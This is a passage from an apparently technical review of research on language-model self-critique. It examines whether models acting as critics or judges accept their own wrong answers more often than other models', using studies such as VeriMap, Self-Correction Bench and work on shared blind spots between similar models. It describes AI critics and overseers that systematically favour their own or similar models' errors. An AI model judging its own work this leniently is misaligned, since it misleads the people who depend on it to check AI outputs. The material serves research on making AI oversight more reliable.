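That is close to what Pombal and colleagues found on IFEval, where critics check whether a response follows simple instructions such as avoiding commas. The twelve critics' median ratio there was about 1.07. On LiveCodeBench it was about 1.44, well below GPT-5's. For most critics, then, the two studies' results differ less than their headline figures suggest.

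GPT-5 remains an exception after the conversion. Its ratio of 20.15 means that 95% of its false acceptance rate for its own programs is excess over its rate for unrelated models' programs. With the ratio of 5.45 from the tests that it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both failed, the excess is still 82%. Roytburg and colleagues tested no judge of comparable ability. Their large Qwen and Llama judges date from 2024 and also tended to keep more of their self-preference than smaller models did.

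The tasks also differ. A judge comparing two answers that can't tell which is right will often vote for the wrong one, so the replacements receive many votes, which leaves a lot to subtract. A critic checking one program can reject it, and GPT-5 rejected 98% of the failed programs from unrelated models, which left almost nothing to subtract.

Because models share mistakes, the controls may also remove blind spots along with the confounds. Suppose a judge votes for a wrong answer 70% of the time if it contains the mistake the judge itself made, and 30% of the time if it contains a different one, regardless of the author. Its blind spot is worth 40 points. If 60% of the replacements contain the same mistake, the judge votes for them

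0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54%

of the time, and the measured difference is only 16 points. If all the replacements contain the same mistake, it is zero. The subtraction is right for finding out whether a judge favours its own text over equally wrong text by others, but it may count much of a blind spot as uncertainty.

If this happened often, restricting the replacements to those with the same wrong answer should have reduced the differences further. The difference fell from 12.8 points to 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B, but it hardly changed for Qwen2.5-32B and rose from 4.4 to 13.5 for Llama-3.3-70B. The restriction also drops every question on which no other model gave the judge's wrong answer, so these changes may come from the questions rather than the shared mistakes. Comparing replacements that repeat the judge's mistake with replacements that make a different one on the same questions would measure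 the blind spot directly.

Grouping programs by the critics' accuracy can hide blind spots in a similar way. If several critics share GPT-5's misunderstanding of a problem, they will all misjudge GPT-5's program, which is then classed as hard. Comparing GPT-5's verdicts only with those on equally hard programs removes some of the effect of the misunderstanding, even though that misunderstanding is why GPT-5 accepted its own error.

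## Testing every critic on every generator's errors

In a fully crossed design, each wrong answer goes once to the model that wrote it and once to every other model, so self-critique and cross-critique cover exactly the same answers. Researchers therefore don't have to decide which answers are comparable, as they do when they replace a model's answers with similar ones or group answers by difficulty.

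The researchers collect all the answers beforehand and give every critic the same text and the same prompt. Each critique starts in a fresh context, since a model with its earlier reasoning still in context would have more information about its own answer than the other critics. The researchers also leave the answer's author out of the prompt, so authorship labels can't affect the results.

### Separating the three effects

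The invented table of models A, B and C from the first section shows how the calculation works. A accepted 60% of its own errors, and the other cells give an estimate of how many it would have accepted if it had no own-error effect. C accepted 80% of A's errors. But A was stricter than C, because it accepted 40% of B's errors and C accepted 70% of them. If A were also 30 points stricter than C with A's errors, it would accept 50%. It actually accepted 60%, so its own-error effect is 10 points. Writing the critic first and the generator second,

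own-error effect of A = AA − (CA + AB − CB) = 60 − (80 + 40 − 70) = 10.

Swapping the roles of B and C gives the same result, 60 − (60 + 30 − 40) = 10.

With only two models, a researcher can calculate the sum of the two own-error effects but not each effect separately, because there are four rates and five unknowns: the overall level, the difference between the critics, the difference between the generators, and the two own-error effects. Three models give nine rates for eight unknowns, and six models give 36 for 17. The extra rates help to check whether the effects are additive, as the calculation assumes.

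If models A and B tend to make the same mistakes, A will be lenient with B's errors as well as its own. This raises AB above the level that A's general leniency would produce, so the calculation underestimates A's own-error effect.

### Own errors in six medical models

Jin and colleagues used a crossed design in VeriMap, their study of medical image questions. Each of the six models judged all 20,394 wrong answers from the five datasets, which produced 122,364 verdicts. Because all the answers were wrong, every acceptance was a mistake by the critic.

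A language model labeled the answers right or wrong by comparing them with reference answers. A human expert checked 100 of the labels and agreed with 98. Label errors at that rate should matter little here, because with about 59% of answers wrong and 2% of labels mistaken, only about 1.4% of the answers labeled wrong would be correct.

Jin and colleagues analysed the verdicts with a mixed-effects logistic regression. It predicts the logarithm of the odds of acceptance, P(accept)/P(reject), as a sum of these terms:

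| Term | What it allows for |
|---|---|
| Critic | Some critics accept more wrong answers than others |
| Generator | Some models' errors are easier to accept, whoever judges them |
| Dataset | Wrong answers pass more easily in some datasets |
| Critic × own answer | The own-error effect, with a separate value for each critic |
| Question | All critics may be lenient on certain questions |
| Input | Undefined in the paper, but probably the individual wrong answer |
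| Question × critic | One critic may be lenient on one question, whoever wrote the answer |

The last three are random effects. The regression treats the values for the thousands of questions as draws from a bell curve centred on zero, rather than letting each vary freely. It estimates the width of the curve and pulls poorly measured values towards zero. The uncertainty about "input" probably makes little difference to the estimates, because all six critics judged every answer, including any that were particularly convincing.

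The question × critic term matters because even a complete table can show a gap when there is no own-error effect. In the earlier two-model example, A accepted its own errors 20 points more often than B's only because it judged answers less accurately on the questions it had failed. With this term, the regression compares a critic's verdict on its own wrong answer with its verdicts on other models' wrong answers to the same question. VeriMap averages about 4.4 wrong answers per question across 4,646 questions, so such comparisons should be common.

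However, the term probably removes only part of the problem. A critic's own wrong answers exist only for questions it failed, where it is likely to be most lenient, but the regression assumes that its leniency on a question is unrelated to whether one of the answers is its own. In the two-model example, a regression of this kind would give A an own-error effect somewhere between zero and 20 points, when the true effect is zero. Adding a term for whether the critic failed the question would correct this, using the existing data. Without that term, the own-error estimates may be somewhat too high.

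The adjusted odds ratios for the six critics' own-error effects ranged from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B (95% interval 2.06 to 2.62) to 8.53 for MedGemma-1.5-4B (7.37 to 9.87). Every effect remained significant after correction for the six tests.

If a critic accepts 60% of other models' errors on some question, its odds of accepting one are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. An odds ratio of 2.32 would raise the odds to 3.48, so the critic would accept 78% of its own errors. An odds ratio of 8.53 would raise the odds to about 12.8, for an acceptance rate of 93%.

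The odds ratio applies to one critic on one question, so these are not average acceptance rates. Its effect on the average is smaller when leniency varies between questions. Suppose a critic accepts 10% of other models' errors on half the questions and 90% on the rest, for an average of 50%. An odds ratio of 4 raises those rates to 31% and 97%, and the average to 64%. The odds ratio calculated from the two averages is only 1.8.

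Jin and colleagues' smaller test, which included both right and wrong answers, gives a more direct measure in percentage points. The next table compares its results for wrong answers with the gaps that the odds ratios would imply if they applied to averages. The calculation of each implied gap starts with the share of its own errors that the critic accepted and divides the odds of acceptance by the odds ratio.

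| Critic | Own errors accepted | Odds ratio | Implied gap | Gap in the smaller test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.5% | 3.17 | 27 | 14 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 86.9% | 5.38 | 32 | 36 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46.4% | 2.37 | 20 | 6 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77.4% | 8.53 | 49 | 13 |
| Lingshu-7B | 66.8% | 2.32 | 20 | 19 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 91.9% | 4.36 | 20 | 18 |

The average gap is about 18 points in the smaller test and 28 points by the cruder calculation. MedGemma has by far the largest odds ratio but one of the smallest gaps in the smaller test. Some of this mismatch may be chance, because the smaller test includes so few wrong answers. The 18-point figure is the better guide to how many more errors a model will miss in its own work.

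### What the effect consists of

Jin and colleagues suggest that the critics may favour their own errors because of shared blind spots, the style of the answers, or some other property of each model, but they don't claim to know the cause. The critics may also prefer everything they write, right or wrong. The smaller test was meant to check for this.

In that test, the critics were on average 17.6 points more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', and 10.5 points more likely to accept their own right answers. Much of the 7.1-point difference comes from Gemma, which favoured its own wrong answers by 36.0 points and its own right answers by 10.0. The average difference for the other five models is 3.3 points. Two of them favoured their own right answers more than their own wrong ones, MedGemma slightly and Phi-4 by 7 points. No single model's difference, expressed as an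 odds ratio, was significant after correction for six tests.

More than half of the critics' preference for their own wrong answers also appears for their own right ones. Critics could show this preference without liking their own writing. A model's own right answers come from questions it can solve, whereas other models' right answers include some to questions it can't. A critic that just solves the question again and accepts any answer that matches its new one would favour its own answers, whether right or wrong.

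Jin and colleagues tested a very similar method, in which the model answers again without seeing its first answer and accepts the first answer if the two agree. Averaged over the five datasets, it accepted about 90% of the models' wrong answers and, judging by the balanced accuracies, about 95% of their right ones. Right answers coincide more often than wrong ones. If, for example, the new answer matched 75% of other models' right answers and 50% of their wrong ones, the critic would accept its own wrong answers 40 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and its own right answers 20 points more often than other models' right answers. A critic can therefore show a stronger preference for its own wrong answers without having any bias specific to errors.

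This also changes how to read the finding that models gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79.0% of cases when they couldn't see the original. In a second analysis of 1,503 wrong answers, the figure was 75.7%, while 8.3% of the new answers were right and the other 16.0% were wrong in a different way or unclear. Another attempt therefore rarely corrects an error. But the models repeated right answers at least as reliably as wrong ones, and some of the repetition may come from decoding settings that allow little random variation. To explain the own-error effect, researchers would also need to know how often a critic's new answer matches the other generators' errors.

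It is possible to make a rough estimate of how much repetition matters from the results on PMC-VQA, one of the five datasets. The models accepted 72.5% of their own wrong answers there. They repeated 85.6% of the wrong answers, and both accepted and repeated 64.9%. If these figures all describe the same answers, the models accepted 76% of the errors they repeated (64.9/85.6) and 53% of those they didn't (7.6/14.4). In general, if a critic repeats a share o of its own errors and a share m of other models' errors, and accepts a share x of the errors it repeats and y of the rest, then

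self-other gap = (o − m)(x − y).

If the critics would also have given half of the other models' wrong answers, the gap on PMC-VQA would be (0.856 − 0.5) × 23, or about 8 points, less than half of the 17.6-point average in the smaller test. This calculation averages over six quite different models and assumes that a model never gives an answer it didn't repeat in a single new attempt, so it may well understate the role of repeated mistakes. Still, the critics accepted many answers they wouldn't have given. Jin and colleagues took 255 cases in which Phi-4 had accepted an answer that differed from its own fresh one, and asked it to judge both. It accepted both in 187 cases, including 63 of the 68 in which one answer was yes and the other was no.

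Yes/no questions could help separate the explanations. They have only one wrong answer, so all models that get one wrong make the same mistake, and their answers can differ only in wording. If a critic still accepts its own wrong "yes" more often than another model's wrong "yes" to the same question, it must be responding to the wording. If the gap disappears, repeated mistakes or trouble with particular questions are more likely explanations. VeriMap includes both yes/no and open questions, so the existing verdicts may be enough for this test.

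The results also come from a narrow range of models and tasks. The critics were small open models, mostly with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, with balanced accuracies between 52.7% and 58.8%. They were unusually lenient on medical images, and in a separate comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on samples of medical images than on general ones. The prompts asked for concise answers, so the critics usually had no reasoning to check. A large model reviewing a written proof would have much more reasoning to check, and its own-error effect could be larger or smaller.

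### How different the other model is

Even in a crossed design, the own-error effect depends on which models are included. For example, Gemma and MedGemma both come from Google, and if they share mistakes, including both should make their own-error effects look smaller. Yet they had the two largest odds ratios in VeriMap, so a shared developer may be a poor predictor of how similar two models' errors are.

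Lu and colleagues had critics judge their own answers, answers by models of other sizes in the same family, and answers by models in other families. The tasks ranged from Sudoku and matrix multiplication to contest mathematics and general knowledge. For the strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, verifier gain (the improvement from keeping only the answers the critic accepts) was largest when critics judged other families' answers, smaller within a family, and minimal when they judged their own.

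They also found that training models to reason made them worse at judging their own answers and better at judging other families' answers. Training raised the average accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models by 8.2% and that of the Qwen3 models by 35.4%. In both families, models accepted more of their own wrong answers after training than before.

But training changed the answers as well as the critic. In the comparison across families, the trained and untrained critics judged almost the same answers, so an improvement is good evidence that the critic got better. In self-critique, the untrained critic judged the untrained model's errors, and the trained critic judged the errors that remained after training, which may be harder to spot. If each version also judged the other's errors, the two changes could be measured separately. Lu and colleagues tested all 37 models as both critics and generators for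 this analysis, so they probably already have those verdicts.

To study similarity more closely, they took the three smallest models from each of four families. Each of the 12 generators had nine critics from other families, which made 108 pairs. For each pair, they converted both models' solutions to the same problems into vectors that represent their meaning, then averaged the cosine similarity of the vectors. The more similar the solutions, the more wrong answers the critic accepted and the lower its verifier gain. False acceptance also rose with similarity in the 24 pairs within families, but gains there were too small to show a clear trend.

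Model accuracy confounds this measure of similarity. Two accurate models will write similar solutions because most of their solutions are right, and the errors they still make may be hard for any critic to find. Similarity could then correlate with false acceptance even if the critics shared no blind spots with the generators.

Lu and colleagues provide more convincing evidence on this point in a second analysis. They measured how predictable each generator's text was to each critic, using the average log-probability the critic assigned to each token. They then subtracted each generator's average across critics, so the trend comes mainly from comparing critics of the same generator, and how easy that generator's errors are to spot can't easily explain it. Critics still accepted more wrong answers when the text was more predictable to them, with a slope of 0.459 across families and 0.238 within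 them. The trend could still reflect general leniency if critics that assign high probabilities to most text also tend to accept more answers. The 108 pairs also involve only 12 models, so they provide much less evidence than 108 independent pairs would.

Models from "different families" in this study can be closely related. Lu and colleagues put versions of the same model from before and after instruction training in different families. Their DeepSeek family consists of Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on reasoning from its R1 model. In 54 of the 108 pairs, both models began as some version of Qwen. If these models share more mistakes than unrelated ones do, the gap between self-critique and cross-family critique is smaller than it would be with a more varied set of models.

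How often two models make the same mistake depends on the pair. In one of Kim and colleagues' datasets, two models from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs when both were wrong, and a shared architecture added another 7.6 points. Agreement was also higher between accurate models. Llama 3.2 90B Vision, which builds on the language model Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer as that model to 97% of the questions both got wrong. For Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, the figure was 99.87%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

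The formula for the self-other gap shows how much this matters. The earlier blind-spot example used acceptance rates of 70% for the critic's own mistake and 30% for others. With those rates, and a critic that always repeats its own mistakes, the gap on multiple-choice questions that both models fail would be:

| Comparison model | Share of errors that match the critic's | Self-other gap |
|---|---|---|
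| Picks one of three wrong options at random | 33% | 27 points |
| Agrees as often as an average pair | 60% | 16 points |
| Agrees as often as the two Llama models | 97% | 1 point |

The critic is the same in every row and misses the same errors of its own. A study would find a large self-other gap if it used only the first comparison model and almost none if it used only the last. Researchers who report such a gap should therefore report how often the comparison models repeat the critic's wrong answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* introduces CAPA, another measure of model similarity that could serve the same purpose. The developer's name alone is not a reliable guide to similarity, as text-unicorn and Palmyra show.

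When an outside critic replaces the generator, the critic's ability matters too. *The Self-Verification Cliff* tested models on 86 competition mathematics problems, where they chose the best of eight sampled answers rather than writing critiques. Letting a stronger model from another family choose instead of the generator improved the results by 3.5 points, while a weaker one reduced them by 2.3. These differences amount to three problems and two problems, so chance could explain both. But the effects run in opposite directions, as one would expect if ability matters as well as independence. A weak outside critic may miss more errors than the generator, even without sharing its blind spots, because it understands the problems less well.

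### Critics trained on other models' errors

A critic may also judge its own answers poorly because it wasn't trained on similar ones. Researchers often train critics on errors that they inserted by hand or collected from other models or an earlier version of the same model. If the critic's current errors are of a different kind, its score on them will be lower for a reason that has little to do with authorship.

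In *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in two models that they trained over three rounds. In each round they collected answers from the current version of the model. A larger model, given the correct solutions, then critiqued the wrong answers, and these critiques became training data for the next version. Each new version was therefore trained on critiques of its predecessor's errors, not its own. The researchers then had each version critique answers from all three rounds. The scores are percentages, with self-critique in bold.

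| Model and critic | Round 1 answers | Round 2 answers | Round 3 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, round 1 | **22.2** | 21.1 | 18.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, round 2 | 26.9 | **25.4** | 19.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, round 3 | 27.2 | 27.8 | **20.1** |
| Qwen2.5-7B, round 1 | **25.1** | 24.8 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, round 2 | 31.5 | **26.2** | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, round 3 | 30.6 | 32.5 | **24.8** |

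Bao and colleagues report that critics from later rounds did best on answers from the round before. For example, the round 3 version of Qwen scored 32.5% on round 2 answers and 24.8% on its own. They take this as evidence that a mismatch between training data and current answers harms self-critique.

That comparison stays within one critic's row of the table, and every critic did worst on round 3 answers. For both models, the round 3 version was the best critic of those answers. Averaged over each complete table, self-critique scored only about one point lower than critique of the other rounds' answers, with 22.6% against 23.5% for DeepSeek-Math and 25.4% against 26.4% for Qwen. Most of the apparent weakness in self-critique comes from the difficulty of the later answers.

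Comparing successive critics on the same answers in these tables gives better evidence for the mismatch. Between rounds 1 and 2, Qwen improved by 6.4 points on round 1 answers and by 1.4 on round 2 answers, but got 0.3 points worse on round 3 answers. Between rounds 2 and 3, it improved most on round 2 answers. DeepSeek-Math shows the same pattern, so in all four cases the largest improvement was on answers from the round that had just supplied the new training data. Some of the differences are small, though. Qwen's last round of training improved it by 6.3 points on the answers it had trained on and by 5.5 on its new answers.

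Bao and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the models on critiques of their current answers. Qwen initially got 28.7% of answers wrong and corrected 11.7% of all answers, a repair rate of about 41%. The repair rate was about 26% for a version trained by an earlier method with three rounds of collected critiques. The reinforcement-learning version also had a slightly higher damage rate, at 9% against 7%. The two methods differ in their rewards as well as in whose answers the model practises on, so the whole improvement can't be credited to training on current answers.

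Researchers could test the influence of training data by training two copies of one model, one to critique the original model's errors and the other to critique a different model's errors. Both copies would train on the same number of examples, of similar difficulty, and then judge new errors from both generators. If practice explains the self-other gap, each copy should do better on the kind of errors it trained on, and the usual disadvantage in self-critique should shrink or disappear for the copy trained on the original model's errors. If both copies still miss more of the original model's errors, after adjusting for how easily other critics detect them, they probably have a blind spot that practice didn't remove.

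## The same error in the model's turn or the user's turn

A crossed design holds the errors constant by giving several critics the same answers. Researchers can also do this with a single model by showing it the same wrong text twice, once in its own turn of a conversation and once in the user's message. Ken Tsui's Self-Correction Bench, published in 2025 and revised in 2026, uses this method. Because the mistake is worded identically, neither version can contain a subtler error or a harder question.

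The simplest items contain errors like 1 + 1 = 3. In the internal version, the user asks for the answer to 1 + 1, and the model's turn already contains "The answer is 3." Tsui wrote that sentence, but it is placed where the model's own output would be, and the model continues from there. In the external version, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model begins a new reply. In Tsui's example, the model adds nothing in the internal version but explains in the external version that the answer is 2.

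This design is closer to an authorship-label experiment than to self-critique in the usual sense, because the model under test didn't make the mistake in either version.

Tsui measures the gap with

blind spot = 1 − internal accuracy / external accuracy,

where accuracy is the share of items on which the model ends up with the right answer. Suppose a model corrects 80% of the errors in the external version and 20% in the internal one. Its blind spot is 1 − 20/80 = 75%. A weaker model that corrects 20% and 5% also has a blind spot of 75%, although its two accuracies differ by only 15 points. The measure is the share of external success that disappears when the error moves to the model's turn, not the share of errors that the model misses.

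The benchmark has three datasets:

| Dataset | Items | Questions | Where the errors come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 286 | One-step questions about numbers and the alphabet | A fixed rule, such as being off by one |
| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | Arithmetic word problems | A language model told to put one mistake in a chosen step |
| PRM800K-SC | 448 | Competition mathematics | Model-written solutions with human labels for each step |

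One PRM800K-SC problem asks how many ways five Democrats, five Republicans and one Independent can sit around a table if each party sits together. The solution uses 5!/2 = 60 orders for each group of five instead of 5! = 120, so its answer is 7,200 instead of 28,800.

### The size of the gap

Tsui tested 14 open models without extended reasoning, including several Qwen3 models with thinking mode off. The blind spot averaged 64.5%. The next table gives the models' average accuracy in each condition, including a third in which Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

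| Dataset | External | Internal | Internal with "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the responses against the correct answers. Its grades matched those of both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 95.0% of 238 samples, so grading errors are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

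Two closed models also had blind spots, but these were largest on different datasets. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the SCLI5 errors in the external version and only 42.7% in the internal one, a blind spot of 57%. On the two harder datasets, its blind spot was about a third. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a blind spot of 16% on SCLI5, 63% on GSM8K-SC and 79% on PRM800K-SC.

### What changes along with the role

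Moving the error from the user's message to the model's turn changes both its apparent author and its place in the conversation. Tsui concedes that the content is the same but "positioned differently". When the error is in the user's message, the model has to start a reply. If the error is in its own turn, the model is either partway through that turn or has already given a complete answer and can stop.

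Some of the gap on SCLI5 probably arises because models stop without writing anything. Empty responses count as failures, and they were common for several models, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4% of the internal errors on SCLI5 but 25.4% on PRM800K-SC. A model that can repair a quarter of the competition problems can presumably see that 1 + 1 isn't 3, so it more likely treated "The answer is 3." as a finished reply. In the two harder datasets, the main test cuts the solution off before it gives a final answer, so the model has a reason to continue. Tsui found a much larger blind spot when the text already included a final answer, which suggests that where the text ends matters even when the role stays the same.

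The external version also makes it easier to solve the question from scratch. The user's message contains the whole question, and the model gets credit for reaching the right answer whether or not it examined the user's reasoning. In the internal version, the model has to interrupt a solution already under way. Suppose a model ignores the user's solution and solves 90% of the questions from scratch, but corrects only 10% when it has to continue from the error. Its blind spot would be 89%, even though it never evaluated the user's solution. Tsui's marking model also recorded whether each external reply criticised the user's reasoning correctly, so the existing data may show how often models solved the question without evaluating the user's solution.

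A better-matched test would put the error in a completed earlier turn, either the model's or the user's, and follow it with the same message in both cases. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used the model-turn half of this design to study preferences. They inserted a complete reply into the model's earlier turn, then had the user ask for one final answer. Adding a version with the same text in an earlier user message would separate the effect of role from the effect of position.

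Tsui's evidence from inside the models doesn't separate role from position either. Tsui identified a direction in the models' activations associated with conversational role, and shifted the activations along it while the model processed an internal error. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K-SC, the strongest shift raised accuracy from 1.9% to 31.4%, compared with 2.8% for a random shift of the same size and 65.2% in the external version. Shifting along this direction therefore affects correction, and it also worked on datasets other than the one Tsui used to find the direction. But Tsui computed the direction on GSM8K-SC, where role and position change together, so it could represent either or both.

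Tsui also left any instruction to check the text out of both versions, to keep the prompts as similar as possible. This is a sensible control, but it means the benchmark measures unprompted correction. A model that rarely corrects itself unprompted may still find the same flaws when asked for a critique. The 64.5% figure therefore isn't an estimate of how much worse self-critique is than cross-critique. Experiments in which the model is asked for a critique and explicitly told different things about who wrote the answer come closer to that comparison.

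### "Wait" and the training data

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, from 64.5% to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less, raising accuracy on GSM8K-SC to about 61% and 60%. This is good evidence that the models could correct most of the injected errors within their own turn, so inability can't be the main reason for the gap.

They are weaker evidence that "Wait" would improve a model's ordinary answers. Every item in the three datasets contains an error, so anything that makes a model doubt the text will tend to help. On GSM8K-SC, "Wait" raised the share of errors repaired by 61.3 points. If 95% of a model's answers were right and it repaired its natural errors equally well, accuracy would rise only if "Wait" damaged fewer than

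0.05 × 61.3% / 0.95 = 3.2%

of the right answers. To find out, researchers would have to add the word after right answers too.

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples used to train models to follow instructions. Whether written by people or models, these examples usually give polished answers rather than ones that make a mistake and then correct it. In the conventional instruction datasets Tsui examined, only 5% to 10% of responses contained a sentence opening with a correction marker such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the median response contained 30 such sentences in one and 170 in the other.

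Models trained on such reasoning had small, sometimes negative, blind spots. DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B by training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on reasoning written by its R1 model. On a task that required tracking shuffled objects, the original Llama model corrected 93.1% of external errors and 12.7% of internal ones, while the retrained model corrected 97.3% and 95.0%. The retrained model also had a smaller blind spot on a logical deduction task, at 23% compared with 47%.

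In a more direct test, Tsui fine-tuned a model on 5,306 examples containing errors and corrections, which reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. It is not entirely clear what models learn from this training, because such examples teach a model both to keep writing after an apparent answer and to doubt what it has written, and either habit would raise internal accuracy.

### Injected errors and natural errors

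Tsui injected the errors, so the same text could appear in both versions. However, an injected error may differ from the mistakes a model makes itself, and the model may not process the surrounding text as it would its own output.

Wang and colleagues studied the second problem by inserting text that argued for one side of a harmless preference, such as independent games over blockbusters. When asked whether an earlier passage was its own, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the insertions that opposed its usual preference, depending on where they appeared, and never denied writing its real output. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models identified an insertion, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer. If inserted mistakes have similar effects, models may treat some "internal" errors as external, and the test could underestimate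 the blind spot. This is probably a bigger problem for recent models than for most of those Tsui tested.

Errors that look realistic can still be unusually easy to correct. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to notice mistakes in four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. For training, they inserted errors into correct solutions and followed each error with an admission of the mistake and the right step. They then cut off new solutions just after the first error and checked whether the model recognised it. Some of these errors were injected, and others were made by a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

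On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of injected errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of injected errors and 20% of natural ones. Qwen2.5 still recognised 78% of the natural errors in multiplication, but it corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the injected errors.

The injected errors resembled the models' own mistakes. For multiplication, Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 injected errors at each place where a model had gone wrong, and these included the model's exact mistake in at least 95% of cases. The difference probably comes from where the errors occur. An injector can put a wrong sum in a step that the model would have calculated correctly, whereas a natural error occurs in a step that the model got wrong. The same wrong sum can be easy to correct in the first kind of step and hard to correct in the second. These models had been trained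 to correct only injected errors, which would widen the difference, so the drop may be smaller in models without this training.

Wu and colleagues also tried having language models write more realistic errors, but the models often wrote that they were making a mistake, or made implausible ones. GSM8K-SC also uses a language model to insert errors, so it could have the same problem, although Tsui's instructions specified the step and type of mistake.

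Tsui also took natural errors that three small models had not corrected in their own output and showed them to the same models in the user's turn. Some of the errors came from ProcessBench, which contains model-written math solutions, and others from RewardBench 2, a test for models that score responses.

| Model | Source of its errors | Number of errors | Corrected in the user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
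| Qwen2-7B | ProcessBench | 198 | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ProcessBench | 172 | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ProcessBench | 274 | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RewardBench 2, factual questions | 76 | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench 2, factual questions | 130 | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench 2, mathematics | 138 | 4.3% |

Qwen2.5-7B corrected 57.6% of the external errors in PRM800K-SC. It corrected a smaller share of its own errors, partly because those questions were harder, but even without the olympiad-level problems in ProcessBench, the share was only 12.5%. By construction, the model had already failed these questions, so it may not know how to solve them whether the answer appears in its own turn or the user's.

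These figures are compatible with the 64.5% because they measure something different. The 64.5% is the share of a model's success on injected errors that disappears when the errors move into its own turn. The natural-error figures measure the share of mistakes left in a model's own work that it would correct if they appeared to come from a user, which is about 74 out of 988, or 7.5%, across the six samples. So the role effect could be large for errors that a model can correct and still explain few of the errors it leaves behind.

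Even the 7.5% may overstate the role effect. Tsui selected errors that the models had failed to correct the first time, so their internal accuracy on this set is zero. The blind-spot formula would therefore give 100% for any model that corrected even one error in the external version. A second attempt in the model's own turn might also have corrected a few. Researchers could measure this by having the model continue several times from just after its own error and comparing its success rate with its rate in the external version.

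Tsui acknowledges that the injected errors may not match those that each model makes, but argues that they isolate correction from other influences and allow a fair comparison between models. Tsui adds that the gap appears in all three datasets, which range from artificial errors to realistic ones, and that models' results are correlated across them. These are good reasons to use injected errors to study the effect of moving a mistake between turns. But the 64.5% is not a forecast for natural errors, since even the most realistic dataset contains mistakes that another model made.

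### A spectral explanation

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) proposes a mathematical explanation for Tsui's gap. It represents the model's internal state after step t by a vector hₜ, and the effect of a small change in one state on the next by a matrix Jₜ = ∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁. The product of these matrices, F, describes how a disturbance grows or shrinks over the whole text. The spectral radius of F, ρ, is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. Under repeated application of F, every disturbance eventually dies out if ρ is below 1, and some grow if ρ is above 1.

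Their central theorem is that a model has a blind spot if and only if ρ is at least 1. Another is that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction if and only if its relative effect on the internal state exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

The proof of the first theorem treats an internal error as a disturbance to the model's state and an external error as fixed text in the prompt. In Tsui's experiment, both errors are fixed text that the model reads, so the proof relies on a difference that the experiment doesn't have. Petrova and Vejsiu also assume that each state equals the previous one plus an update. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, such updates are added from layer to layer within each token, not from one token to the next.

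The second theorem has trouble accounting for the result it is meant to explain. When ρ is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, so any word would pass it, and Petrova and Vejsiu call it "vacuous" there. But according to their first theorem, models with ρ in this range are the only ones with a blind spot. They explain the success of "Wait" using ρ = 0.95, a value at which there should be no blind spot to reduce.

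Their measurements on four text models do follow the predicted order:

| Model | Estimated ρ | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.31 | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.22 | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 0.81 | 9.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.74 | 7.4% |

However, the two models with low values of ρ are also the two trained to produce long reasoning, and Tsui had already found small blind spots in such models. Petrova and Vejsiu attribute the low values to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. That explanation doesn't fit DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, which DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's written reasoning. Tsui's training-data explanation fits this model's small blind spot better.

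The paper is also weak as a replication. Its main results put the blind spot at 64.5% without intervention, exactly Tsui's average for 14 models, although the four text models in the table average 35.7%. The 6.9% result for "Wait" is exactly what an 89.3% reduction from 64.5% would produce. Both figures look carried over from Tsui rather than newly measured. The 61.5% for Qwen2.5-7B is close to the 57% average implied by Tsui's accuracies for that model, but the results tables omit the internal and external accuracies needed to check it. No other attempt to replicate the gap seems to have appeared.

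## Authorship labels, instructions and conversation history

Tsui's benchmark moved an error between turns but kept its wording the same. Ordinary comparisons of self-critique and cross-critique may also change the request and the conversation around the answer. In self-critique, a follow-up message might ask the model to find the mistake in "your previous answer". In cross-critique, a new conversation might open with a student's solution and ask whether it is correct. RealCritic avoids most of these differences by using one prompt for both conditions. Where they do occur, they can push the self-other gap in different directions:

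| Difference | In self-critique | In cross-critique | Probable effect on self-critique |
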